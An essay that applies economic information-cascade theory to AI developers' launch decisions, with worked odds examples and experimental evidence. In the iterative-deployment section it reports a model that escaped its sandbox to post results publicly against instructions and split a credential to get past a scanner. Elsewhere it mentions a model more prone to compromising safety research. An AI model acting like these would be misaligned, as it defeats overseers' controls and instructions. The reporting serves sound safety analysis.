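# Deployment cascades: inferring acceptable risk from rivals' AI model releases

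## What a rival's launch shows and what it hides

In a deployment cascade, AI companies release models one after another, each taking its rivals' earlier launches as a sign that a given level of capability is safe and setting aside warnings from its own tests. The idea comes from economics, where an information cascade occurs when it is optimal for people to act the same way regardless of their private evidence. Nobody has shown that AI developers behave like this, and simpler hypotheses could also explain why one launch follows another.

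A developer is a company or laboratory, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains and releases frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. A launch makes a model available outside the developer through a product, an interface that other software can call, or downloadable weights, which are the numbers a model acquires in training. A model whose weights outsiders can download is called open-weight. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, because the copies are on other people's machines. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, reports that a US export-control directive led Anthropic to shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every user in 2026.

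### How a developer decides to launch

Before a launch, a developer tries to find out what its model can do and what could go wrong. Anthropic described its procedure in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026. The company runs automated tests and uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. It also brings in outside experts for red-teaming, in which they attack the model as a hostile user would. Specialists write up the findings and colleagues criticise them. The Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, then decides how the findings affect the company's risk assessment. Anthropic also publishes broader Risk Reports every three to six months. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together make the final decision on those reports, then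 inform the board.

Whether a model's risk is acceptable depends on its safeguards as well as its test results, because safeguards can make a dangerous capability tolerable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard process, in which a developer compares the risk with criteria set beforehand, adds safeguards if the risk is too high, and reassesses it until it is acceptable or the developer cancels the launch. The developer also chooses how widely to launch. It may begin with a few selected customers, or keep the model on its own servers, where it can monitor how people use it.

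A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards before launch. The first appeared in September 2023, and by December 2025 there were twelve. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation nonprofit METR, compares them. All twelve cover deployment safeguards, nine set capability thresholds, and nine give conditions for halting a launch. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before launch for models that reach its "High" threshold, and during development as well for those that reach "Critical". California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework.

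A rival who reads a company's safety framework still learns rather little about what the company will do. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the best was 34%. The frameworks used phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as pausing development, and it was often unclear who held the final decision or a veto. The scores apply to documents, so a low one doesn't prove careless practice, but it does mean that outsiders can't easily infer from a launch what standard the model met.

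Two decisions from 2026 show how loosely a launch can be tied to the risk thresholds in a developer's framework. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a few partners, for cyber defence, after the model proved able to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. The company said its policy had not required this restriction. OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September with stronger protections, after concluding that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest threshold in OpenAI's framework, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

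### What rivals can see

The launch and the terms of access are public. Rivals can usually also read a system card, a technical report in which the developer describes the model's capabilities, safety tests, limitations and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. Anthropic ran most of the reported tests in-house, though outside testers also contributed to the launch decision.

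Rivals can also test the model themselves. Most of the figures for competitors' models in that card come from published results, but Anthropic ran some of the comparisons itself. Direct testing is probably the best evidence a rival can get, since it doesn't depend on the developer's candour. But rivals can only test a hosted model with its safeguards on, while the developer has also tested a version without them internally.

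System cards contain bad news, so an attentive rival learns more from them than from a bare announcement. OpenAI reported at launch that Astra was harder than its predecessor to monitor through its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. In the September card, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". But Simula found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because the results depended on internal tools, proprietary methods or very large computing budgets. Simula also found safety regressions behind the card's reassuring headline, including a result from UK government testers that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. OpenAI's and Google's cards had similar limitations.

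Even a complete and candid card can be hard to apply to another company's model, because a launch reflects a judgment about a model and its safeguards together. OpenAI accepted Astra with stricter isolation during development, training against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) and monitoring of all its tool use by outside customers. A rival with an equally capable model but weaker monitoring can't rely on OpenAI's conclusion, because OpenAI never judged that combination.

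### What stays inside the company

Private evidence is what a developer knows from its own tests and rivals do not see. Some of it is in written reports that the public sees only in part. Anthropic's policy allows it to redact its public Risk Reports for legal reasons, to protect intellectual property or privacy, and to keep dangerous details from people who might use them. The company promises to acknowledge each redaction and to share the full text with at least 200 employees, who can then weigh evidence that competitors don't have.

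Other private evidence is hard to write down. Mythos Preview reached the top of many of the tests Anthropic could score objectively, so the company had to rely on performance trends and its staff's impressions of the model. Anthropic also admitted that it had discovered oversights late in the process, which had put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities. If Anthropic had not published this, its decision would have looked the same to outsiders.

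Disagreement among staff is even harder to observe. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* lists what the public never learns about a launch: which researchers argued for more testing, which capabilities worried them, and how often an objection changed the plan. Some staff speak publicly when they leave. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) recounts that David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October 2026 and wrote that AI firms were not being "nearly careful enough". OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. The Next Web quotes Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, as complaining when he left in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". These statements are evidence, but they come late and from a skewed sample, because staff who think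 the testing was adequate have little reason to resign and speak out.

Rejected launch dates are even harder for rivals to see. If a developer plans to launch in March, gets a bad result and waits until June, its rivals see only the June launch. If it never launches, they can't tell whether it held back a finished model or had none ready. There are exceptions. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without a general release, and almost four weeks before launching Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical capabilities in the model. But usually only decisions to launch are public, so a developer that counts its rivals' visible decisions will overestimate how often they choose to launch.

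### Four ways a launch can matter to a rival

A launch may affect what other developers do next through any of four channels.

1. It can change their beliefs about danger, as footprints across a frozen pond lead a walker to think the ice is thicker than she had supposed.
2. It can raise the cost of waiting, as a shopkeeper who still doubts that Sunday trading pays will open on Sundays once the shop opposite is taking his customers.
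3. It can change the baseline for added risk, as one more bonfire makes little difference to a street that is already full of smoke.
4. It can produce later outcomes to learn from, as a family waits to see whether the neighbours' new boiler lasts the winter before buying the same one.

Only the pond and boiler examples involve learning whether something is safe. The walker at the pond relies on somebody else's decision to cross, while the family with the boiler waits for a result. The shopkeeper has learned nothing about whether Sunday trading pays, and the smoke is no healthier than before. One launch can work through all four channels at once, so a quick follow-on launch (one that comes after a rival has released a model of similar capability) is weak evidence for any particular explanation.

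### Odds and likelihood ratios

Writing probabilities as odds makes it easier to calculate how much a developer should learn from a rival's launch. If a model has a 50% chance of being safe, the odds of safety are 1 to 1. At 75%, they are 3 to 1. The strength of a piece of evidence is measured by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the model is safe divided by the probability of seeing it if the model is dangerous. Multiplying the old odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds.

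Suppose a test returns "clear" for 70% of safe models and 30% of dangerous ones, and "alarm" for the rest. The likelihood ratio of a clear is then 0.7 / 0.3, or 7/3. A developer that starts at even odds that a model is safe and gets a clear moves to odds of 7 to 3, a 70% probability of safety. An alarm has a ratio of 3/7 and would lower the same developer's probability to 30%. Two clears give odds of 49 to 9, or about 84%, if the tests err independently. If both tests rely on the same flawed benchmark, the second clear adds much less evidence.

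A rival's launch also has a likelihood ratio, which depends on the rule the rival follows. The table uses the same test, starts at odds of 1 to 1, and assumes the two companies' models are either both safe or both dangerous.

| The rival launches | Chance of launch if safe | Chance of launch if dangerous | Likelihood ratio | Probability of safety after the launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only after a clear | 70% | 30% | 2.33 | 70% |
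| after every clear and half of all alarms | 85% | 65% | 1.31 | 57% |
| whatever the test shows | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |

Outsiders see the same launch in all three rows. The rows differ in how the rival treats its own alarms, which is the part of the decision outsiders know least about.

### Existing research

As of December 2026, no published study appears to apply cascade theory to AI developers' launches. The neighbouring work supplies pieces of the problem.

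Research on cascades involving AI has studied actors other than developers. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) examines language models that copy one another, and reports that the more capable of 13 models were less prone to copying. Wang (2026), in *AI in Information Cascades*, starts with financial analysts who see each other's recommendations. Their shared belief in a stock rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.845, the same steps as two clears in the example above. Wang focuses on what happens when decision-makers come to rely on a common AI signal.

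Formal work on developers mostly concerns competition. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models release as a game with a penalty for delay, and tests a range of penalties because the true ones are not observable. Qi's *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* studies the incentive to be first to market. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that an opponent's behaviour affected how people played a simulated race. However, the paper notes that its design leaves out features of real races, including repeated public signals and uncertain capabilities, and a deployment cascade would depend on both. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes some secrecy by making firms' internal capabilities observable only after a lag.

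The closest formal work is *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, in which two competing laboratories, each with a private warning system, decide whether to start a costly safety project and whether to share their evidence with each other. Because they fear losing position, they demand too much evidence before acting, so even compelling warnings fail to produce a joint response. Selective disclosure worsens the problem, because a laboratory that suspects its rival of exaggerating discounts the evidence it receives. A deployment cascade differs in that developers would draw conclusions from rivals' launches rather than from warnings that rivals choose to share.

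## How developers can all launch against their own evidence

An industry can launch a dangerous model even if every company in it tests honestly, reasons correctly and stands to lose heavily from a mistake. Economists explained how this kind of failure can happen in two 1992 papers, using examples such as choosing a restaurant and planting hybrid corn. Their argument assumes only that people decide in turn and see what others did but not what others knew, which is roughly the position AI developers are in.

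### The theory of information cascades

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private tip, which may be wrong, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A arrives first and goes to A. The second person can work out what that tip was. Her own tip favours B, so the two cancel out, and she goes to A because of its 51% chance. The third person learns nothing from her choice, because she would have gone to A whatever her tip was. He is therefore in the same position as she was and also goes to A, as does everyone after him for the same reason. All 100 people end up at A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

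The second person loses nothing by following, but she deprives the other 98 of her tip. If she had acted on it, the third person would have gone to B, and so would everyone after him. Banerjee calls this harm to others a herd externality. The harm can be so large that people who didn't yet know their place in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing one another's choices.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, independently reached a similar conclusion and introduced the term "information cascade". Someone in a cascade copies the people before her regardless of her own information, so the next person learns nothing about that information from her action. If his information is no better than hers, he also copies, and so does everyone after him.

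People also copy one another for other reasons. They may fear punishment for dissent, want a product that works better when others have it, or like to fit in. Those pressures grow as more people join. A cascade doesn't get stronger as it grows, because everyone who joins after it starts is only following those before them, so a little public news can end it.

When people can see only each other's actions, anyone who follows the crowd against her own information hides that information from those who decide later. If the evidence were public, they could still use it, and a long enough run of contrary evidence would turn the crowd around. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of seeing only actions in a simple case where adopting and rejecting start out equally promising. If each person's information is right 75% of the time, the crowd ends up in the right cascade only 81% of the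 time, however many people there are. With public evidence, that figure would approach 100% as the crowd grew.

### Six developers, two clears and four alarms

Suppose six developers finish similar models one after another. Either all six models are safe or all six are dangerous, and before any testing the odds that they are safe are 4 to 1. Each developer runs one test, which gives the right answer 80% of the time, so a safe result multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 and a dangerous result divides them by 4. The tests err independently. Each developer sees every earlier decision to release or withhold, but none of the earlier test results.

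A developer gains 1 unit by launching a safe model, loses 9 by launching a dangerous one, and gains nothing by withholding. If p is the probability that the model is safe, the expected value of launching is p − 9(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.9. The launch threshold, the odds of safety above which a developer prefers launching to withholding, is therefore 9 to 1.

Developer 1 gets a clear, which raises its estimated odds of safety to 16 to 1, and it launches. An alarm would have lowered the odds to 1 to 1 and made it withhold, so anyone watching can infer the clear. The public belief, the probability of safety that anyone could infer from past launches and disclosures alone, rises to odds of 16 to 1. Developer 2 also gets a clear and launches at 64 to 1. An alarm would have lowered its odds to 4 to 1 and made it withhold, so observers can infer this clear too, and the public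 belief rises to 64 to 1.

Developer 3 then gets an alarm, which lowers its odds from 64 to 1 to 16 to 1. That is still above the threshold, so it launches. It would also have launched after a clear, so from here on nobody can infer a developer's test result from its launch, and a deployment cascade has begun. Developers 4, 5 and 6 also get alarms, and each repeats developer 3's calculation and launches. The last column of the table shows what the odds and decisions would have been if every developer had published its result.

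| Developer | Own test | Public belief beforehand | Odds after own test | Decision | If all results were public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clear | 4 to 1 | 16 to 1 | launch | 16 to 1, launch |
| 2 | clear | 16 to 1 | 64 to 1 | launch | 64 to 1, launch |
| 3 | alarm | 64 to 1 | 16 to 1 | launch | 16 to 1, launch |
| 4 | alarm | 64 to 1 | 16 to 1 | launch | 4 to 1, withhold |
| 5 | alarm | 64 to 1 | 16 to 1 | launch | 1 to 1, withhold |
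| 6 | alarm | 64 to 1 | 16 to 1 | launch | 1 to 4, withhold |

Developer 3 makes no mistake, since it would have launched even if it had seen all the evidence available by then. Developer 4 is the first to miscount, because it can't tell that developer 3 had an alarm and so counts only one of the two alarms. All six results together give odds of 4 × 4² / 4⁴, or 1 to 4, that the models are safe. At that 20% chance of safety, each launch is worth −7, but developer 6 values its own launch at about +0.4 from what it can see.

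The public belief also stays permanently at 64 to 1. A hundredth launch would be no more reassuring than the third, even though a long run of launches looks like strong evidence.

The same six results in a different order could have led to no launches. If developer 1 gets an alarm and withholds, the public belief falls to 1 to 1. Even a clear would then raise developer 2's belief only to 4 to 1, so it withholds whatever its test shows. Every later developer does the same, which makes this a withholding cascade. Two clears and four alarms can arrive in 15 orders. Ten begin with an alarm and produce no launches, four produce one or two, and only the order with both clears first produces six.

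### How often a cascade goes wrong

If the models are dangerous, each test has a 20% chance of wrongly showing a clear. A deployment cascade begins straight away if developers 1 and 2 both get clears, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If developer 1 gets an alarm, a withholding cascade begins. If developer 1 gets a clear and developer 2 gets an alarm, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, the two results cancel. The public belief returns to 4 to 1, and developer 3 faces the same situation developer 1 did. The chance d of a deployment cascade therefore satisfies d = 0.04 + 0.16d, so d = 0.04 / 0.84, or about 4.8%.

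If the models are safe, each test has a 20% chance of a false alarm. A false alarm on the first test is enough to start a withholding cascade. A clear result followed by a false alarm, which has a 16% chance, returns developers to where they started. The chance of a withholding cascade, w, therefore satisfies w = 0.2 + 0.16w, which gives 0.2 / 0.84, or about 24%. The chance that neither a launch cascade nor a withholding cascade has begun after six developers have decided is only 0.16³, or 0.4%.

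Watching rivals is still better than ignoring them. A developer that relied on its own test alone would launch a dangerous model 20% of the time, compared with 4.8% for one that decides late and follows the developers before it. The average value of a developer's decision would be 0.28 in isolation, is 0.52 when it can see earlier decisions, and would approach 0.80 with unlimited public evidence. Learning from earlier decisions therefore captures a little under half of the possible gain. However, it also makes errors happen together. Two false clears can lead the whole industry to launch a dangerous model, whereas a false clear in isolation leads to only one bad launch.

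With these stakes, needless caution is also much more common than a dangerous run of launches. But the example counts only the developer's own stakes, and much of the harm from a dangerous model might fall on other people. Suppose a developer bears a loss of 3 instead of 9, which lowers its launch threshold to 3 to 1. A single launch now starts a deployment cascade, because the next developer is still at 4 to 1 after an alarm. A single decision to withhold no longer starts a withholding cascade, because a clear would bring the next developer back up to 4 to 1. The chance that a dangerous model leads to a deployment cascade rises from 4.8% to 24%, and the chance that a safe one leads to a withholding cascade falls from 24% to 4.8%.

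Better testing by a leading developer can have a similar effect. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that when the best-informed person goes first, everyone else may follow. In the example with the original stakes, suppose developer 1 has a test that is right 91% of the time. Its launch raises the public odds that the model is safe to about 40 to 1. Developer 2's odds are still above 9 to 1 after an alarm, so it launches too. The industry then relies on developer 1's test alone. A dangerous model gets through 9% of the time, nearly double the earlier figure, although the chance of withholding a safe model falls from 24% to 9%.

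A cascade also removes the incentive to test. The test is worth 0.28 to developer 1 and about 0.24 to developer 2 after one launch, because a bad result would change what they do. It is worth nothing to developer 3. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of three decades of research, reports that people stop gathering private information once they have enough predecessors to copy, even if gathering it costs only a little. Later developers in a deployment cascade might therefore test too lightly to find anything alarming, so few would launch despite a bad result. Safety frameworks and legal duties give real developers other reasons to test, so this effect is probably weaker among them than in the theory.

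### Whether people behave this way

The calculations assume that people draw correct conclusions from one another's choices. The first well-known test, Anderson and Holt's *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), gave some support for this assumption. Students guessed in turn which of two equally likely urns an experimenter was using, and earned money for correct guesses. Each student privately saw one ball, whose marking indicated the correct urn two-thirds of the time, and heard the earlier guesses but not the draws behind them. If the first two guesses match, the third student should make the same guess whatever their own ball suggests. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the earlier guesses made them rational. Hung and Plott repeated the experiment in *Information Cascades* (2001) and also observed substantial cascades.

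Matching guesses don't prove that the students reasoned the way the theory assumes. Huck and Oechssler (1999) tested this in *Informational cascades in the laboratory* and found that the simple rule "follow your own signal" explained their data much better than correct updating did.

The broadest evidence supports the same conclusion. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined 13 experiments and examined situations where a participant would have earned more by following others against her own signal. Most participants did not follow, and participants overall earned 53% of what they could have, hardly more than if they had chosen at random. On average, they overruled their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although any odds above 1 to 1 should have been enough.

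Later work found a smaller bias, which helps the cascade account, since developers who trust their own alarms too much won't launch against them. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment also titled *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, noted that Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability of the signals from the data, although the participants knew the true figures. Using the true figures on 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people, they found that participants followed others 60% of the time when they should have, compared with Weizsäcker's 44%, and earned 87% of the possible amount. People overruled their own signal once the probability that it was wrong reached about 61%, or odds of roughly 1.6 to 1. In a separate experiment with almost 20,000 observations, the same three researchers found almost no bias.

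The difference between the two estimates happens to change the outcome in the six-developer example. Under the uncorrected estimate, a developer demands twice the proper odds before overruling its own test, so it would launch after an alarm only at odds of at least 18 to 1. Developer 3 is at 16 to 1, so it withholds its model. Its rivals can infer the alarm, and only the first two models reach the public. Under the corrected estimate, a developer requires about 14 to 1, and all six launch as before.

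Even the larger bias would only delay a cascade. If developer 3 had also received a clear, and its rivals understood that its launch depended on that result, the public belief would reach 256 to 1. Developer 4 would then launch even after an alarm, which would leave its odds at 64 to 1. The chance of a deployment cascade when the models are dangerous would fall from 4.8% to 1.2%, while the chance of withholding safe models would rise only slightly, to just under 25%. A little stubbornness therefore helps all later developers. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes the same benefit from overconfident entrepreneurs, who reveal their information by acting on it when others would follow the crowd.

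People also learn most readily from runs of identical choices, such as a series of launches with no visible refusals. Weizsäcker found that when everyone before them had made the same choice, early players mostly followed their own signals, but later players were relatively quick to learn from others. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues attribute the better decisions to the information in such runs being more valuable rather than easier to interpret. Either way, a developer is most likely to set aside an alarm when the history is unanimous.

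The 2021 survey cites field experiments in which professional traders in Chicago followed other people's incorrect choices against their own signals, and research on transplant queues in which patients turned down good kidneys because earlier patients had refused them. The kidney case resembles a withholding cascade with very high stakes. These results make it plausible that experts can fall into cascades, but none of them measures how an AI company weighs its own tests against a rival's launch. A company may trust its own test more than a student trusts a ball from an urn, because it designed the test, or it may be glad of a reason to discount a result it dislikes.

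### Which assumptions fit AI developers

The basic structure of the cascade model fits AI releases well, since developers launch in sequence and rivals see the launches but only part of the testing. Partial disclosure doesn't rule out a cascade. In an extension of the model that Bikhchandani and colleagues describe in their survey, each person sees the private signal of the person immediately before them, but wrong cascades still form and can last forever.

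The order in the example is fixed, but real developers choose when to launch. That choice changes the timing more than the result. The survey describes a model by Zhang in which the best-informed person has the least to gain from waiting. Everyone waits until that person acts, then they all follow at once, relying on that one person's information. A burst of launches soon after a leader's would fit this pattern, though the same burst could occur if developers lose something by waiting.

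Developers have more options than launching or withholding. They can serve a few partners first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or add safeguards until they are comfortable. If a developer's decisions varied smoothly with its beliefs, rivals could infer those beliefs and there would normally be no cascade. But a few intermediate options may not be enough to prevent one. In one of the survey's examples, each person's signal is right 70% of the time and large errors are penalized especially heavily. When a middle option is added to the two extremes, the first person takes it regardless of her signal, and everyone else copies her. A limited release could have the same effect if every developer considered it the prudent choice regardless of its own test results. Finer test results can also weaken or prevent a cascade, since a sufficiently alarming result would outweigh any number of launches.

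The assumption that developers test independently is doubtful, because they often use the same benchmarks and methods. A developer that allowed for this overlap would be slower to follow its rivals, while one that ignored it could become far too confident. After five launches in the six-developer example, the correct public belief is odds of 64 to 1. A developer that mistook every launch for another independent clear result would put the odds at 4,096 to 1, and modest bad news would not change its mind. This error is known as correlation neglect. Experiments and models of it are about people in general, so how prone developers are to it is unknown.

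The developers in the example also have the same stakes and know that they do. In practice, a company with little to lose may launch at lower odds than a cautious one. Suppose developer 2 has a threshold of 3 to 1 and gets an alarm that leaves it at 4 to 1, so it launches. Rivals who believe its threshold is 9 to 1 will infer that it got a clear and raise the public belief to 64 to 1, when it should have stayed at 16 to 1. Developer 3 then gets an alarm of its own and launches at what it takes to be 16 to 1. The correct figure is 4 to 1, well below its threshold. Differences in caution can therefore lead a developer into a dangerous launch that it would have withheld if it had known its rival's threshold.

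Perhaps the most fragile assumption is that all the models are safe or dangerous together. Suppose there is a 90% chance that developer 3's model is safe if the earlier ones are and dangerous if they are, and a 10% chance that it is a separate case with the original 4 to 1 odds of being safe. Even if the odds that the earlier models are safe have reached 64 to 1, the odds for developer 3's model start at only about 28 to 1. An alarm lowers them to about 7 to 1, so developer 3 withholds. A modest doubt about whether the rival's model is comparable is therefore enough to stop the cascade from starting after two launches. This makes the account more convincing for risks that depend on a general level of capability, such as whether models of a certain strength help amateurs make weapons, than for risks that depend on one company's training methods or safeguards.

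Finally, the example assumes that everyone sees decisions to withhold, but these often stay secret. That secrecy could favour launching. The survey describes a model by Guarino, Harmgart and Huck in which people see how many others have adopted something, but not who declined or how many came before them. In that model, only adoption cascades can occur, and in a large population one is certain to occur whether or not adoption is the right choice. When people have some idea of their place in the queue, as in a model by Herrera and Hörner, a lack of adoptions becomes a warning and rejection cascades are possible again. AI developers fall somewhere between the two models, since they have only a rough idea of which rivals could have launched by now.

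## The case that a rival's launch is good evidence

In the cascade model, each developer sees only whether a rival launched. Real developers can also read the rival's system card, see what outside testers found and watch what happens once many people use the AI. If that information is good enough, a developer that follows its rivals is simply learning from them.

Following a rival can be sound even when the launch is all that anyone sees. In the six-developer example, a deployment cascade begins about 76% of the time if the models are safe and 4.8% of the time if they are dangerous. Models are also four times as likely to be safe as dangerous to begin with, so cascades on safe models outnumber those on dangerous models by 64 to 1. A developer that joins a cascade is therefore right 98.5% of the time, and should be 98.5% confident that the models are safe. Eyster and Rabin (2010), two economists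 who criticise the standard theory, accept that rational followers are generally right as often as they expect to be. Rational people who end up 99% confident that they have chosen the better restaurant are right 99% of the time, and on average nobody loses by watching the others.

### The argument for gradual deployment

Some developers go further and argue that public use is itself a safety test. Under an approach it calls iterative deployment, OpenAI releases a system, studies how people use and misuse it, and applies the lessons to the next one. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared malicious uses. It then expected human-level AI to arrive in a sudden jump, and thought the only way to practise for that was to treat weak systems with exaggerated caution. It now expects a series of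 steadily more useful systems, and argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" because developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks stronger models should be released in smaller steps. In a talk published by STVP (2024), an entrepreneurship programme at Stanford University, he said that OpenAI would "have to deploy even more iteratively" and watch more closely where its models worked and failed. He still held this view in November 2026, when he told a conference that facing reality was the only known way to make the technology safe, according to the Chinese news report *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (凤凰网, 2026).

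The best recent example is in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes a model built to work on one problem for very long periods. When staff began using the model, it misbehaved in ways the company's tests had missed. It was told to post some results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted them on a public website as well. When a scanner blocked it from using a login credential, it split the credential in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them. OpenAI paused access, turned these failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour when OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, so it restored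 limited access. It concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

This is good evidence for limited, monitored use, but weaker evidence for launching. The failures were found inside the company, where staff could pause the model, and rivals learned of them only because OpenAI chose to publish. The argument for iterative deployment is mainly about what a developer learns from its own models. It supports following a rival only if the rival shares what it learns.

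Sam Altman doubts that developers know much about each other. *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* (Katz, 2026) reports that he answered a question about Anthropic's safety practices with "I don't know", and added that Anthropic didn't really know what OpenAI was doing either. He had a motive to raise doubts about a competitor the day before its expected stock market debut, but the second half of his answer was about his own company. Outside assessors may reduce this ignorance. Two days earlier, OpenAI had announced that it was bringing in independent researchers from groups including METR and Apollo Research to evaluate its models.

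Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected that the company's post on safety and alignment sets the burden of proof in favour of releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, as Fortune (2025) reported. A rival that followed that standard would launch despite most warnings, so its launch would be weak evidence of safety. But OpenAI also says in the post that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and that it may offer riskier models only to trusted users or in constrained settings.

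### Rare but decisive findings

In the six-developer example, every alarm divides the odds of safety by 4, so no single alarm can outweigh a public belief of 64 to 1. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, analysed a more general case in which some people have much stronger evidence than others. They found that everyone can settle permanently on the wrong choice if there is a limit to how strong one person's evidence can be, but not otherwise.

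Suppose that a developer occasionally finds something far worse than an ordinary alarm, such as a demonstration that its model can defeat every safeguard around it. If that finding is 1,000 times as likely with a dangerous model as with a safe one, it moves the odds from 64 to 1 in favour of safety to about 16 to 1 against, and the developer withholds the model. Its rivals know that its launch threshold is 9 to 1, so they can infer that it found something that divided the odds by at least 7, and this single refusal can undo a long run of launches. Launches still have some value as evidence, because each one means that another developer looked and found nothing so serious.

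The result is less comforting for a small industry because it describes what eventually happens in an endless line of people. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of making such a discovery if the models are dangerous. The chance that at least one of developers 3 to 6 makes it is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%, so about four in five bad cascades would last through all six launches. Bikhchandani and colleagues add that no one could tell from data whether overwhelming evidence is extremely rare or doesn't exist. They also report that even a small cost of gathering evidence removes the guarantee.

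Rivals must also be able to see the refusal, and developers often keep such decisions secret. Even a public refusal can be hard to interpret if developers differ in caution. Smith and Sørensen found that when people want different things, their beliefs can settle at a point where no one can tell from past choices which option is right. That extreme outcome seems unlikely here, since all developers presumably prefer launching a safe model to launching a dangerous one, but a rival may still attribute a refusal to unusual caution.

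### Learning from what happens after a launch

Evidence can continue to arrive during a cascade if people see the results of earlier choices as well as the choices themselves. This favours launching in one respect, because a model in public use produces far more results than one on a private server. An industry that wrongly launches a model will probably discover the mistake eventually, but it may never learn that it was wrong to withhold one.

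Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model by Cao, Han and Hirshleifer that shows how people can get stuck on a familiar option. One option pays either 1 or −1, and the other pays either 2 or −2. As soon as anyone tries an option, everyone learns what it pays. If the early evidence favours the first option and it turns out to pay 1, people may stay with it and never discover that the second would have paid 2. Launching is the untried option in an industry that has settled on withholding its models.

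Seeing results doesn't always lead people to the right choice, though. The same survey covers a model by Wolitzky in which people see how things turned out for others but not what they did. When one option is cheaper but less likely to succeed, people may never learn which is better, however many results they see. Similarly, AI developers can see that a rival's launch went well but may not know whether expensive monitoring was the reason. A developer that copies the launch with cheaper monitoring may get a different result.

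More informative reports can make a wrong cascade more likely. In a model by Le, Subramanian and Berry, each person can read a review by someone who has already tried the product. When the reviews are more precise, people stop relying on their own information sooner. A somewhat more detailed system card might have the same effect, although publishing all the test results would prevent it.

### How much an uneventful month shows

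"It has all gone quite well so far," Altman told Axios (2026) in September, adding that the challenge would get harder as models became more capable. An uneventful record is evidence of safety, but the strength of that evidence depends on how quickly people would notice that a model was dangerous.

Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of causing visible harm in any month, and a safe model never causes any. A month without visible harm then has a probability of 1 if the model is safe and 0.9 if it is dangerous, so each such month multiplies the odds of safety by 1 / 0.9, or about 1.11. A clear test in the six-developer example multiplies them by 4. It takes about 13 months without visible harm to match one clear test, because 0.9¹³ is roughly a quarter. The table gives the same calculation for other rates of harm.

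| Chance of visible harm per month if the model is dangerous | One quiet month multiplies the odds of safety by | Quiet months equal to one clear test |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 2 |
| 20% | 1.25 | about 6 |
| 10% | 1.11 | about 13 |
| 1% | 1.01 | about 138 |

A few quiet months are therefore strong evidence about harms that would appear quickly, such as a model readily helping with common scams, but very weak evidence about rare disasters. At a 1% monthly rate, a rival would need more than eleven years of uneventful use to learn as much as from a single clear test. At a 10% rate, a developer that starts at odds of 4 to 1 and follows after three quiet months has moved only to about 5.5 to 1.

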